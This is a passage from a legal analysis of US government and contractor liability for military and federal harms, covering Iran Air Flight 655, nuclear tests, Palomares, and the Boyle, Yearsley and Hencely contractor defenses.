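The USS *Vincennes* was a cruiser with the Aegis combat system, which uses radar and computers to track many targets at once and direct missiles at them. On the morning of July 3, Iranian gunboats reportedly fired on the ship's helicopter. The *Vincennes* followed them into Iranian waters and opened fire. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used, and headed toward the ship. The crew mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter, and Captain Will Rogers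 fired two missiles at it about seven minutes after takeoff.

### What the system showed and what the crew believed

In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes showed an airliner climbing normally inside its assigned air corridor, but the crew had believed that a fighter was diving toward them.

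The belief that it was a fighter came from a misread signal. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer radio queries with codes. Flight 655 sent only a type of code that both civilian and military planes use, but one operator saw a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his screen as it left the runway, but his equipment stayed set to pick up signals from near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on. Fogarty thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

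The altitude error is harder to explain. Less than half a minute before Rogers decided to fire, a crew member began reporting that the plane was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment," in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort information to fit that expectation. Rogers could not easily catch the mistake, because he was directing the gunboat battle and his large screens did not display altitude. His air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on a console but passed the report on without checking it. Another officer told Rogers that the plane might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it.

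Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Fogarty still found nobody negligent, because Rogers had less than four minutes to decide and the plane had not answered repeated warnings. General George Crist, the regional commander, criticized the adviser for not checking the altitude and reported an administrative censure. The Secretary of Defense ordered the censure withdrawn, according to a memorandum in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

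Fogarty also blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly so close to a battle. But he accepted that the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the emergency frequency, and that the Navy's warnings did not make clear which plane they were meant for.

No court decided whether the crew had been negligent. A trial would have tested the Navy's account, which had already changed once. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first announced that the plane was diving, outside its corridor and flying faster than 500 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Fogarty's findings contradicted him on all three points.

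### Did the shootdown happen in a "time of war"?

The relatives accused the United States of operating the *Vincennes* negligently and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system of designing it badly. Judge Stephen Reinhardt rejected both claims in the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

Judge Reinhardt rejected the government's broadest argument, that courts should not judge military operations. The Supreme Court had reviewed the Navy's seizure of two fishing boats during the Spanish-American War and ordered their return. Damages are also less intrusive than an order telling the Navy what to do. The families lost because he thought Congress had kept the government's immunity for combat. Judge Kleinfeld, who agreed with the result, would also have held that the Constitution leaves decisions about military operations to the President.

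Congress had not declared war on Iran, so Reinhardt had to decide what "time of war" meant in the exception. He observed that the United States had fought in Korea, Vietnam, Grenada, Panama and Iraq without declaring war. He concluded that a time of war exists when the executive branch deliberately commits American forces to "an organized series of hostile encounters on a significant scale" with another nation's military, and that the escort campaign met that test.

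This reading lets a president extend the government's immunity by starting hostilities, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. It also makes the words "time of war" almost redundant, since combat on that scale is nearly always a war in the ordinary sense, though the words may still exclude an isolated clash.

The practical argument for Reinhardt's reading is that Congress has not declared war since 1942, so limiting the exception to declared wars would have made it almost useless. But even with that limit, the discretionary-function and foreign-country exceptions would have barred many of the claims from later battles.

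### Why the mistake did not matter

Reinhardt wrote that immunity depends on "the nature of the act and not the manner of its performance." Firing at a plane to protect a ship is combat, whether the plane turns out to be a fighter or an airliner. He added that the government would have been immune even if the crew had deliberately shot down a civilian plane, as long as they did it for a military purpose. For the same reason, it made no difference who had started the fight or that the ship was in Iranian waters.

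The text of the FTCA strongly supports his view that the combat exception covers mistakes. The Act covers only negligent or otherwise wrongful acts, so an exception limited to carefully conducted combat would exclude almost nothing.

His policy reasons are less convincing. He thought Congress did not want troops to worry about liability in battle, and that few Americans would want to punish them for defending themselves. But the Treasury, not the sailors, would have paid any judgment, and it could not have included punitive damages. A commander might still hesitate if plaintiffs could later challenge his decisions at trial.

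Reinhardt also thought it made little sense to compensate a few victims of negligence when war harms so many innocent people intentionally. That argument applies better to the residents of a bombed city than to passengers from six countries on a scheduled flight. The President had also singled out these families already by offering to pay them.

American law has sometimes allowed tort suits over wartime acts. In the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), Justice Thomas cited an 1804 case in which a Navy captain was held liable for seizing a Danish ship, and an 1852 case in which an Army colonel had to pay for taking a merchant's goods during the war with Mexico. But both cases concerned seized property, and neither officer could rely on a statutory exception.

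The families could also invoke the Public Vessels Act, which lets people sue over harm done by government ships. The Act has no exception for combat, but Reinhardt read one into it. He reasoned that most claims against naval ships fall under the Act instead of the FTCA, so without a similar exception in the Act, the FTCA's reference to "naval forces" would mean very little. This was the weakest step in the opinion, because it added an immunity that Congress had not written. Kleinfeld reached the same result with a better argument. The Act makes the government liable only where a private ship would be, and he found no case applying it to a warship in combat.

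### The claims against the makers of Aegis

Private companies do not have sovereign immunity, but Reinhardt held that federal law overrode the design claims. He read the exception to mean that nobody owes reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs authorized force, so making the manufacturers pay would impose the duty that Congress wanted to rule out. He acknowledged that Aegis might be meant partly to protect American sailors, but said it was surely not meant to protect the enemy.

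The exception's text keeps certain claims against the United States out of court, but it does not establish that the victims were owed no care. The passengers were not enemy forces, and one reason to give a crew good information about a plane is to keep them from shooting down the wrong one. Reinhardt relied partly on the plane's failure to communicate that it was civilian. The plane did send its transponder code throughout the flight, and Aegis recorded it, although a military plane could have sent the same kind of code.

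The families might have lost the design claim anyway, because the manufacturers could have answered that the correct altitude was available on several consoles and that the crew misreported it. But Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, and Crowe wanted the displays to separate crucial information from the rest. Both suggestions support the claim that the design contributed to the disaster. *Hencely* has since narrowed the protection for wartime contractors, which makes this part of *Koohi* less secure.

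### Iran's case and the 1996 settlement

Iran had a form of recourse that was not open to the families. It complained to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, and was unhappy with the response. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016) reports that Iran then brought a case under two aviation treaties before the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between countries.

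The United States filed preliminary objections in March 1991, according to the International Court of Justice's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*. In August 1994 the two governments announced that they were negotiating, and they reached a settlement on February 9, 1996, before the court had decided who was right.

The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million to settle this case and several unrelated Iranian claims. The agreement filed with the International Court of Justice set aside $61.8 million of that for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The settlement did not cover victims from other countries, so dividing the $61.8 million by all 290 deaths gives too low an average. Kleinfeld had mentioned in 1992 that the government had already paid passengers' estates, probably those of the victims from other countries. *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian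 Jet*, by Briscoe, reports that the State Department said none of the money would go to Iran's government.

The payment was ex gratia, meaning the United States admitted no legal duty to make it. The President had offered such payments "for humanitarian reasons" soon after the shootdown, according to a Justice Department opinion, *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries*. Kleinfeld wrote that, for foreign policy reasons, the government had avoided acknowledging wrongdoing.

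The Iranian families did not have to prove that anyone was negligent, which spared them a difficult trial. But they waited seven and a half years, and the amount depended on a negotiation that also covered other disputes. They also needed a government willing to press the case. An American passenger's family could not have used this route, because the United States would not have sued itself.

### Combat, support and training

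The exception covers more than firing weapons. In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), the Ninth Circuit defined combatant activities to include those "both necessary to and in direct connection with actual hostilities." Supplying ammunition to ships in a combat area would qualify. But the court held that the exception did not cover the alleged pollution of a clam farm in Washington State by Navy ships that had returned from the war.

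Training at home is also outside the exception, even if it prepares troops for war. Reinhardt cited a 1964 decision that allowed a suit over an air disaster caused by negligence on a military training mission.

Support work during a war is harder to classify. Contino and Kuersten describe *Clark v. United States* (1996), in which a soldier blamed his child's birth defects on toxins in Saudi Arabia and on medicines and shots the Army had given him during the Gulf War. The trial court held that the exception barred his claim. If giving troops medicine counts as combatant activity, little that an army does in a war zone would fall outside the exception. The court also relied on the Feres doctrine, so it did not need to read the exception so broadly.

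Software that helps choose targets probably counts as part of combat when American forces use it in a war. Reinhardt held that tracking and identifying a possible threat are combatant activities, because a ship cannot defend itself without them. If a program mistook a bus for a missile launcher and American forces destroyed it, the passengers' families would have no claim under the FTCA, whether the error came from the software or from the person who trusted it. Crowe stressed that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that people had to make that judgment. The government would still be immune if a newer system made the identification itself and got it wrong.

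The result would probably be the same if a government programmer had introduced the error in a Virginia office years before the war. The exception bars claims "arising out of" combatant activities, and the bus passengers' deaths would arise out of the strike.

If the same software sent a drone into a house during a test in Nevada, the combatant-activities exception should not apply. The homeowner would still have to prove negligence and get past the discretionary-function exception. A strike by a civilian intelligence agency may also fall outside the combatant-activities exception, whose text covers only the military, the naval forces and the Coast Guard. A single peacetime cyberattack may fall outside it too, because it would not meet *Koohi*'s definition of a time of war.

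## What can people outside the United States claim?

People injured outside the United States usually cannot sue the U.S. government under the FTCA, even if the mistake that injured them was made inside the country. The Act excludes any claim "arising in a foreign country." The United States has often paid foreign victims anyway, but its own officials decided whether to pay and how much, usually after bargaining with the victims' government.

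### Why the Act stops at the border

An early draft of the foreign-country exception barred only claims by foreigners. In 1942 the Attorney General asked Congress to extend it to claims by anyone, including Americans. Under the Act, liability depends on the law of the place where the employee acted, and Congress did not want foreign law to decide what the United States owed. A congressman asked whether this meant that someone harmed by an American official in England could not sue. The Assistant Attorney General said yes, and that such a claim would have to go to Congress.

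The US Supreme Court applied the exception strictly in *United States v. Spelar* (1949). Mark Spelar, a flight engineer for an American airline, died in a crash during takeoff from an air base in Newfoundland. The United States ran the base under a 99-year lease from Britain. Justice Reed held that Newfoundland was still a foreign country because Britain had kept its sovereignty. Less than a year earlier, the Court had held that the leased bases were "possessions" of the United States under a federal wage law. Justice Jackson agreed that Spelar's estate could not sue, but pointed out the odd result that a worker on such a base could sue for overtime pay but not for an injury.

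In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the US Supreme Court extended the exception to Antarctica, which has no government. John Smith, a carpenter for a federal contractor at McMurdo Station, left the marked route on a recreational hike, fell into a crevasse and died. His widow argued that the government should have warned him about crevasses beyond the marked paths.

Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for eight justices, relied on a dictionary that defined "country" as a region or tract of land. He added that the Act requires courts to apply the law of the place, and that Antarctica has no tort law to apply. Justice Stevens dissented, quoting *Spelar*, which had defined a foreign country as territory under another nation's sovereignty. He would have applied the law of Oregon, where the widow lived. Stevens had the better argument about the purpose of the exception, since there was no foreign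 law to avoid. He also worried about accidents in outer space, where Rehnquist's reasoning would probably bar claims too. The high seas are different, because separate statutes let people sue the United States over many maritime accidents.

### Decisions made at headquarters

For years, some plaintiffs avoided the exception by suing over what officials had done in the United States. If an agency in Washington trained or supervised someone badly and that person then hurt somebody in Germany, several appeals courts treated the claim as arising in Washington. Lawyers called this the headquarters doctrine.

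The Drug Enforcement Administration believed that Humberto Alvarez-Machain, a Mexican doctor, had helped prolong the torture of one of its agents. It hired Mexicans to abduct him and fly him to Texas, where agents arrested him. After a judge acquitted him, he sued the United States for false arrest. The Ninth Circuit let him sue because officials had planned the abduction in California, but the US Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004).

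Justice Souter reversed that ruling. He reasoned that a lawyer can trace almost any injury abroad to poor training or supervision at home, so the headquarters doctrine could leave the exception with almost no claims to bar. When Congress passed the FTCA, state statutes that used "arising in" referred to the place of injury. Most courts at the time also applied the law of that place, so allowing headquarters claims would have led them to apply the foreign law that Congress wanted to keep out. The exception therefore bars every claim based on an injury suffered in a foreign country, wherever the employee made the mistake.

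Alvarez-Machain's lawyers could answer that many states no longer automatically apply the law of the place of injury, so some of these claims would involve only American law. Souter replied that Congress had based the exception on where a claim arises, and that the Act's reach should not vary with each state's rules. Justices Ginsburg and Breyer agreed that Alvarez-Machain had to lose, but would have determined where the claim arose by where the last significant act or omission took place.

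### An error in Virginia

Suppose a federal engineer in Virginia installs a faulty update in software that helps balance the electric grid on both sides of the Canadian border. The power fails in Buffalo, New York, and across the river in Fort Erie, Ontario. Patients on home ventilators die in both places.

The Buffalo families can bring an FTCA claim, but they have to prove negligence and get past the discretionary-function exception, which should be possible if the engineer skipped a test that the agency's rules required. The Fort Erie families will lose even if they prove the same facts, because the deaths happened in Canada. Citizenship makes no difference, so the family of a Canadian who died in Buffalo has a claim and the family of an American who died while visiting Fort Erie does not.

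Virginia's courts still generally apply the law of the place of injury. Without the exception, a federal judge would probably have had to decide the Fort Erie claims under Ontario law, as Congress feared. The families might have been able to sue under Ginsburg's test. The engineer's update was arguably the last significant act, since nobody in Canada did anything wrong.

They cannot sue the engineer either. Under *United States v. Smith* (1991), employees stay immune even when an exception protects the government. That case involved the foreign-country exception, and the defendant was a doctor accused of injuring a baby during delivery at an Army hospital in Italy.

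### The *Lucky Dragon*

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as scientists had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the announced danger area. All 23 crew members became ill.

The Japanese fishermen were on the high seas, so the foreign-country exception might not have barred them from suing, but *Dalehite*, decided in 1953, probably would have. Japan's main complaint, as the US State Department (1954) recorded it, was that the United States had not set an adequate danger area or taken enough precautions. An American court would very likely have called the boundaries of a danger area a planning decision, which *Dalehite* protected from suit.

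The two governments negotiated instead. Drumright (1954) reports in *Compensation for Japanese Injured in Bikini Incident* that the American embassy first suggested $150,000. Japan estimated its losses at slightly more than $7 million. About $800,000 of that was direct damage, and the rest was mostly lost profits, lower fish prices and government spending. The American ambassador, John Allison, considered the problem "primarily political and not legal."

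The settlement amount rose as political pressure grew in Japan. Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died in September, and Allison sent his widow a check for one million yen, then worth about $2,800. Japan's foreign minister told American officials that he had failed to settle for $1 million and that another attempt at that figure would bring down his government. After the government fell in December, Robertson (1954), in *Bikini Compensation*, advised accepting $2 million because the new cabinet faced an election and would not agree to anything that looked bad at home. A board that coordinated foreign policy among federal agencies approved the sum, and the money came from the foreign-aid program.

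The US State Department (1955) offered the $2 million ex gratia, "without reference to the question of legal liability," in full settlement of all claims by Japan and its nationals. Japanese diplomats believed the United States was legally liable but did not press the point. They had asked the Americans to leave out the wording about liability, but an embassy officer called that wording essential.

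The payment came ten months after the test, faster than in most cases in this history, and was more than double Japan's estimate of its direct damage. But Japan's cabinet decided how to divide the money and gave most of it to the fishing industry. Kuboyama's family received about $15,000, and the other crew members about $5,500 each.

### The Marshall Islands

The United States governed the Marshall Islands under a United Nations trusteeship when it tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958. The trusteeship did not make the islands American territory under the FTCA. A federal appeals court held in 1958 that Kwajalein, one of the atolls, was a foreign country.

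The 1954 test also contaminated inhabited atolls, including Rongelap. Ten years later, Congress paid the people of Rongelap $950,000, or about $11,000 each. By the early 1980s, islanders had filed lawsuits in the United States for billions of dollars, many over the loss of their land. An agreement between the two governments ended those suits in 1986, when the islands became a sovereign state. The United States paid $150 million into a fund to settle all past, present and future claims.

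The agreement also created the Nuclear Claims Tribunal, which sat in the Marshall Islands and began work in 1988. The tribunal listed illnesses that radiation can cause and paid a fixed amount for each, up to $125,000, to people who had been in the islands during the tests. They did not have to prove that fallout had caused their illness, which is the hardest part of a radiation case. As a result, the tribunal must have paid some people whose cancers had other causes.

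The tribunal could award whatever it thought fair, but the agreement set aside only $45.75 million to pay its awards. It awarded about $96 million for illness and paid in installments, and many recipients died before the last one. It also awarded about $2.3 billion to the people of four atolls for lost and contaminated land. The money ran out by about 2009. Bikini and Enewetak had received less than half of one percent of their land awards, and Rongelap and Utirik had received nothing.

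The property awards may have been too high, since the United States took no part in the hearings and never challenged the evidence. But the two governments had fixed the $150 million before any tribunal measured the damage, so the sum was unlikely to match it.

The agreement lets the Marshall Islands ask Congress for more compensation if later discoveries make the settlement "manifestly inadequate," but it does not oblige Congress to pay. *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress* (Lum, Thomas and colleagues, 2005) describes the request that the islands' government made in September 2000. The State Department concluded that the request did not meet the agreement's conditions, and Congress has not paid the outstanding awards. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that the agreement also prevented the islanders from reviving their lawsuits. In October 2026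 the UN human rights office was still calling for reparations and the release of classified records (Tamil Guardian, *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests*, 2026).

### Palomares and the Foreign Claims Act

On January 17, 1966, an American B-52 bomber collided with a tanker plane during refueling over Palomares, a farming village in southern Spain. Seven airmen died, and four hydrogen bombs fell. None produced a nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosives in two of them went off on impact and scattered plutonium over the fields. One bomb landed nearly intact, and the Navy took almost three months to recover the last one from the sea.

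The crash killed no villagers, but it left them unable to sell their tomatoes or work their land. The Air Force settled about 500 claims for a total that published sources put between $600,000 and about $710,000, or less than $1,500 a claim on average. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and plants to South Carolina but left some plutonium behind. Spain and the United States announced in 2015 that they intended to finish the cleanup, but in 2023 Spain was still asking the Americans to remove the remaining contaminated soil.

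The armed services have paid claims like these since 1942 under the Foreign Claims Act, which Congress passed to maintain friendly relations with local people. Commissions, usually made up of military officers, can pay residents of foreign countries for deaths, injuries and property damage caused outside the United States by service members or the military's civilian employees. As under the Military Claims Act, they can pay for damage from noncombat activities without finding anyone at fault, and claimants cannot appeal to a court.

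The Act works best for small losses, such as a fence knocked down by an Army truck. The US Congress (1956) raised the limit on each claim from $5,000 to $15,000. The limit is now $100,000, and the Treasury can pay the rest of a larger award. The Act generally excludes combat damage. It also covers only the armed services, so the Fort Erie families could apply if the engineer worked for the Air Force but not if the engineer worked for the Department of Energy.

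Treaties replace this process in many allied countries. If American forces stationed in a NATO country damage someone's property while on duty, the host government normally handles the claim as if its own forces were responsible. The United States then reimburses 75 percent of the payment if it was solely to blame. These treaties cover visiting forces, so they would not ordinarily apply to a mistake by an engineer working in Virginia.

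### Suing in the victim's own courts

The FTCA does not bind foreign courts, but they usually have to respect state immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not judge another country's acts of government. Most countries no longer apply the rule to commercial dealings, so a caterer can sue over an embassy's unpaid bill. The rule still protects military and regulatory decisions. In 2002, for example, Japan's Supreme Court rejected a suit over noise from night flights at Yokota, an American air base near Tokyo, because the flights were a sovereign activity.

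Many countries make an exception to foreign states' immunity for injuries on their own soil. Its drafters were thinking mainly of traffic accidents, and countries disagree about what else it covers. Canada's State Immunity Act has a broad version, which removes immunity for death, bodily injury and property damage that occur in Canada. The Supreme Court of Canada said in *Schreiber v. Canada* (2002) that this can include harm from acts of government. On that reading, the Fort Erie families could probably sue the United States in Ontario.

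Their case would be weaker in most other places. A 2004 UN convention, not yet in force because too few countries have ratified it, applies the exception only if the act happened at least partly in the country where the victim was hurt and the person responsible was there at the time. The American exception does not cover discretionary decisions, and American courts generally require the whole wrong to have taken place in the United States, so a family in Buffalo would struggle to sue Canada over an error made in Ottawa.

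The local-injury exception is least reliable when armed forces cause the harm. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italian courts had to give Germany immunity for crimes its forces committed in Italy during the Second World War.

Even a family that wins in its own courts may not collect. Embassies and military equipment are generally safe from seizure, and an American court would not enforce the judgment against the United States unless Congress had waived immunity. The family would have to find commercial property that the United States owns in Canada, or hope for voluntary payment.

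### Claims by the victim's government

A government can take up its citizens' claims as its own, which lawyers call diplomatic protection. It normally has to show that the other country broke international law and that its citizens first tried any effective remedy in that country's courts. The second requirement should not prevent a claim by the Fort Erie families' government, because under *Sosa* the families have no suit to bring in American courts.

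Canada could also cite a precedent that once went against it. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, the tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms and forests in Washington State. It reasoned that no country may allow serious harm of this kind to cross its border. Whether the principle covers a software error is uncertain, and Canada would probably have to show that the United States had not taken reasonable care. (A treaty on space objects is stricter about damage on the ground.)

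Canada had agreed to that arbitration, and the United States would likewise have to agree to arbitrate a claim against it. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Another country can now sue it there only with its consent or under a treaty that provides for such suits, as Iran did after the United States shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Otherwise the country must negotiate, and it has little leverage if it depends on American aid or protection.

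The victims don't control the negotiation either. Their government may decline to raise the claim, trade it for something else or accept a sum that leaves some of them out. At least 1,000 Japanese fishing boats were in the area during the 1954 tests, according to UPI (2019), and Japan's settlement gave up the claims of all their crews. Records of the crews' exposure did not become public until 2014. A group of former fishermen and relatives then sued Japan for hiding them and lost in 2018. Twenty-nine plaintiffs appealed and lost in 2019, when the appeals court found no deliberate policy of concealment. Jiji Press' *二審も元漁船員ら敗訴 ビキニ被ばく記録訴訟* (2019) reports that the presiding judge said a damages suit could hardly help them and that they would have to look to lawmakers and the government.

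## Can the companies that run or supply the program be sued instead?

Victims can usually sue the private companies that run or supply a federal program, because companies do not have sovereign immunity. But a company has a defense if it followed the government's instructions or built a design the government approved. In April 2026, the Supreme Court refused to give contractors in war zones wider protection for conduct the military neither ordered nor authorized. When a victim wins, the money may come from the Treasury anyway, because the government has often promised to cover its contractors' liability.

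These suits matter because private firms do much of the government's most dangerous work. Judge Schwarzer recounted that when the Atomic Energy Commission took over the nuclear weapons program from the military, its plants and laboratories had about 2,000 military personnel, 4,000 civilian federal employees and 38,000 contractor employees. The FTCA does not cover contractors, so someone hurt by a contractor's employee would generally have had to sue the company.

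### Work that the government ordered

The Yearsleys owned land along the Missouri River in Nebraska. A construction company built dikes there to improve navigation, and the diverted current washed away about 95 acres. The company had also used the paddle wheels of its steamboats to speed up the erosion. The Yearsleys sued the company, and the US Supreme Court ruled against them in *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940).

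Chief Justice Hughes reasoned that a contractor is not liable for carrying out the government's will if the government had the power to authorize the work and the contractor stayed within that authority. Congress had validly approved the river project, and the government had directed the company's work. The paddle wheels made no difference because the lower court had found that they only hastened erosion that would have happened anyway.

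Hughes also noted that if the erosion was a taking, the owners could seek compensation from the government. A person injured by government-ordered work usually has no such alternative. The discretionary-function exception often shields the government from liability for the order, so a court that also excuses the contractor may leave the victim without compensation.

Suppose the Forest Service hires a company to clear rock from a hillside, and the contract specifies twenty pounds of explosive at a marked spot. The company follows the contract carefully, but the shock cracks a neighbor's foundation. State law may impose strict liability for blasting, but *Yearsley* would probably protect the company, because the neighbor is complaining about what the government ordered. If the contract only required the company to clear the rock by October, the company would have more trouble showing that the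 government had directed the blast.

The US Supreme Court held in *GEO Group v. Menocal* in February 2026 that the defense does not spare a company from trial. GEO runs an immigration detention center in Aurora, Colorado, under a federal contract. It made detainees clean common areas without pay, and those who refused risked up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. It paid detainees a dollar a day for other work, such as cooking and laundry. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued under a federal ban on forced labor and Colorado's law against unjust enrichment. The trial judge found in 2022 that the contract had not instructed GEO to adopt these policies, so *Yearsley* did not apply. GEO appealed immediately.

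All nine justices agreed that GEO had to wait until the final judgment to appeal. Justice Kagan explained that an immunity lets a defendant avoid trial even if it broke the law, so an appeal after trial would come too late to protect it. *Yearsley* protects a contractor only because it acted lawfully, so the protection is an ordinary defense that an appeals court can consider after the final judgment. The federal government supported Menocal on this point. GEO's premature appeal had delayed the case for more than three years, and the ruling stops companies from using such appeals to wear down plaintiffs who have less money.

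### Designs that the government approved

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia Beach in 1983 but could not get out and drowned. His father sued Sikorsky, the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward and water pressure would hold it shut. A jury awarded the father $725,000.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the US Supreme Court recognized a defense for manufacturers by five votes to four, although no statute provided one. Justice Scalia started from the discretionary-function exception, which protects the government when it chooses a design. If manufacturers had to pay for following that design, they would raise their prices, and the government would end up paying for its choice after all. He held that state law cannot make a supplier of military equipment liable for a design defect if:

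1. the government approved reasonably detailed specifications for the equipment;
2. the supplier followed them; and
3. the supplier disclosed any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The first two conditions are meant to ensure that an official considered the feature in question. The third keeps a company from hiding a risk to protect its contract.

Scalia gave two examples of claims that could usually proceed. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet both the contract and a state's safety requirements. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no particular interest in which way the hatch opens. He therefore declined to base the defense on the Feres doctrine, which could have protected the maker of a stock helicopter whenever a service member was hurt.

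Justice Brennan, dissenting, objected that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. He also said the defense seemed to cover anything made to order for the government. If an elevator cable snapped in a federal building, the building's designer could invoke the defense even if nobody had chosen to sacrifice safety for another goal.

Brennan's first objection is persuasive, because an official can approve a set of drawings without thinking about the hatch. Under the stricter test that Boyle's father had proposed, a manufacturer that played a significant part in the design would be protected only if it had warned the government of the risks, described the alternatives it knew of, and received clear permission to proceed. Scalia feared that this would discourage companies from helping with designs. But his own test requires a warning only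 about dangers the company knows about, so a company that does little testing has little to disclose. In his *Dalehite* dissent, Jackson had argued that the producer of something dangerous must find out what the dangers are.

### The bombing at Bagram

Ahmad Nayeb worked in a vehicle yard at Bagram Airfield, then the largest American base in Afghanistan. A subcontractor of Fluor, which provided logistics for the base, had hired him under a military policy called Afghan First. The policy required contractors to employ as many Afghans as possible, to help the economy and stabilize the Afghan government. The military learned during screening that Nayeb had been involved with the Taliban, but approved him anyway.

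On Veterans Day in 2016, Nayeb put on a suicide vest and walked toward a five-kilometer race on the base. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, tried to question him, and Nayeb set off the bomb. The blast killed five people and wounded 17. Hencely suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries and is permanently disabled. The Army concluded that he had probably prevented a much greater tragedy.

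The Army's investigation placed most of the blame on Fluor. Base rules required the company to escort Nayeb everywhere except at his work site and to keep him in constant view. Instead, Fluor relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee, and Nayeb went undetected for nearly an hour. He had built the bomb on the base with tools he did not need for his job. Fluor had also failed to discipline him adequately for sleeping at work and leaving his post.

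Hencely could not sue the United States, so he sued Fluor for negligence under the law of South Carolina, where two of its subsidiaries are located. The Fourth Circuit dismissed the case under a rule called battlefield preemption. It held that nobody can bring a tort claim over a contractor's wartime work if the contractor is "integrated into combatant activities" under military command, even if the contractor disobeyed the military.

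### The ruling in *Hencely*

The Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three on April 22, 2026. Justice Thomas began by noting that no statute barred the suit. The Fourth Circuit had relied on the combatant-activities exception, but that exception covers claims against the United States, not against its contractors.

Fluor also relied on *Boyle*. Thomas answered that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government told it to do what the plaintiff is complaining about. The government had required Fluor to hire Afghans, but not to leave Nayeb unsupervised or let him have the tools. Fluor could have obeyed both its contract and South Carolina law, so Thomas compared the case to the air conditioner example in *Boyle* rather than to the helicopter.

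He wrote that even if the federal interest in combat can displace some state law, a court must be able to reasonably treat the contractor's conduct as the military's own. He added that the Defense Department had warned contractors in 2008 not to expect the government's sovereignty to protect them from liability for their own actions.

Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, argued that the Constitution gives the power to wage war to the federal government alone, so a state cannot use its tort law to regulate security on a base in a war zone. He expected the trial to have that effect because Fluor planned to blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base. Officers might have to testify, and a jury might have to judge whether Afghan First was worth the risk. South Carolina courts usually apply the law of the place of injury, so the judge might also have to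 work out what Afghan law required in 2016.

Alito was also concerned that South Carolina law could make Fluor pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages, even if the military was partly to blame. This is a serious objection, because the military knowingly accepted much of the risk. Thomas replied that the Fourth Circuit itself had found that Hencely's claims did not require a court to evaluate military judgments. That answers only part of the objection, because Alito was worried about Fluor's defense as well as Hencely's claims.

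But the Fourth Circuit's rule would also have served the military's policy poorly. Commanders accepted the risk of hiring men like Nayeb on the understanding that contractors would supervise them, so a suit that makes a contractor pay damages for ignoring the escort rules supports that decision.

### Orders, permission and silence

A contractor is now safest when it can point to a specific order. It has no protection under *Boyle* or *Yearsley* if it violated its instructions. Thomas's use of the air conditioner example suggests that it also has no protection if its instructions didn't address the issue and it could have met the state's standard of care.

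If a contract leaves the size of a blasting charge to a company, a neighbor harmed by the blast can probably sue the company. But leaving a choice to a federal employee tends to protect the government from suit, because courts presume that the employee's choice was based on policy.

The difficult cases will be those in which the military may have permitted the contractor's conduct. If a commander knew that Fluor had stopped escorting workers and did nothing, Fluor might argue that the military had authorized the practice. The Court did not decide in *Hencely* how explicit an authorization has to be, because it assumed that Fluor had acted against the military's instructions.

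The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) concludes that the ruling also displaced the tests that the appeals courts in Washington, D.C., and Philadelphia had used. The makers of the Aegis system won in *Koohi* largely because the *Vincennes* was in combat. In a similar suit today, they would probably have to show that the Navy had approved the design of the displays.

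### Iodine from Hanford

Both defenses are especially hard to overcome in strict-liability claims. If a company took every precaution and harm still occurred, the cause was probably the dangerous work itself, which the government had ordered. Residents near the Hanford plant in Washington State overcame this problem because the Price-Anderson Act, a federal statute on nuclear accidents, applied to their claims.

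The government built Hanford during the Second World War to make plutonium, including that used in the Nagasaki bomb. DuPont refused to run the plant, then agreed to do it for one dollar. General Electric took over in September 1946, also without profit. The process released radioactive iodine, which settled on pastures and reached people mainly through cows' milk. The iodine collects in the thyroid, and children were especially at risk.

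Letting the used uranium cool for longer would have reduced the releases but slowed production. General Electric asked for longer cooling times, and the Atomic Energy Commission refused. About 88 percent of the iodine had escaped between 1944 and 1946, according to a government study. After the study disclosed the scale of the releases in 1990, thousands of people sued the companies.

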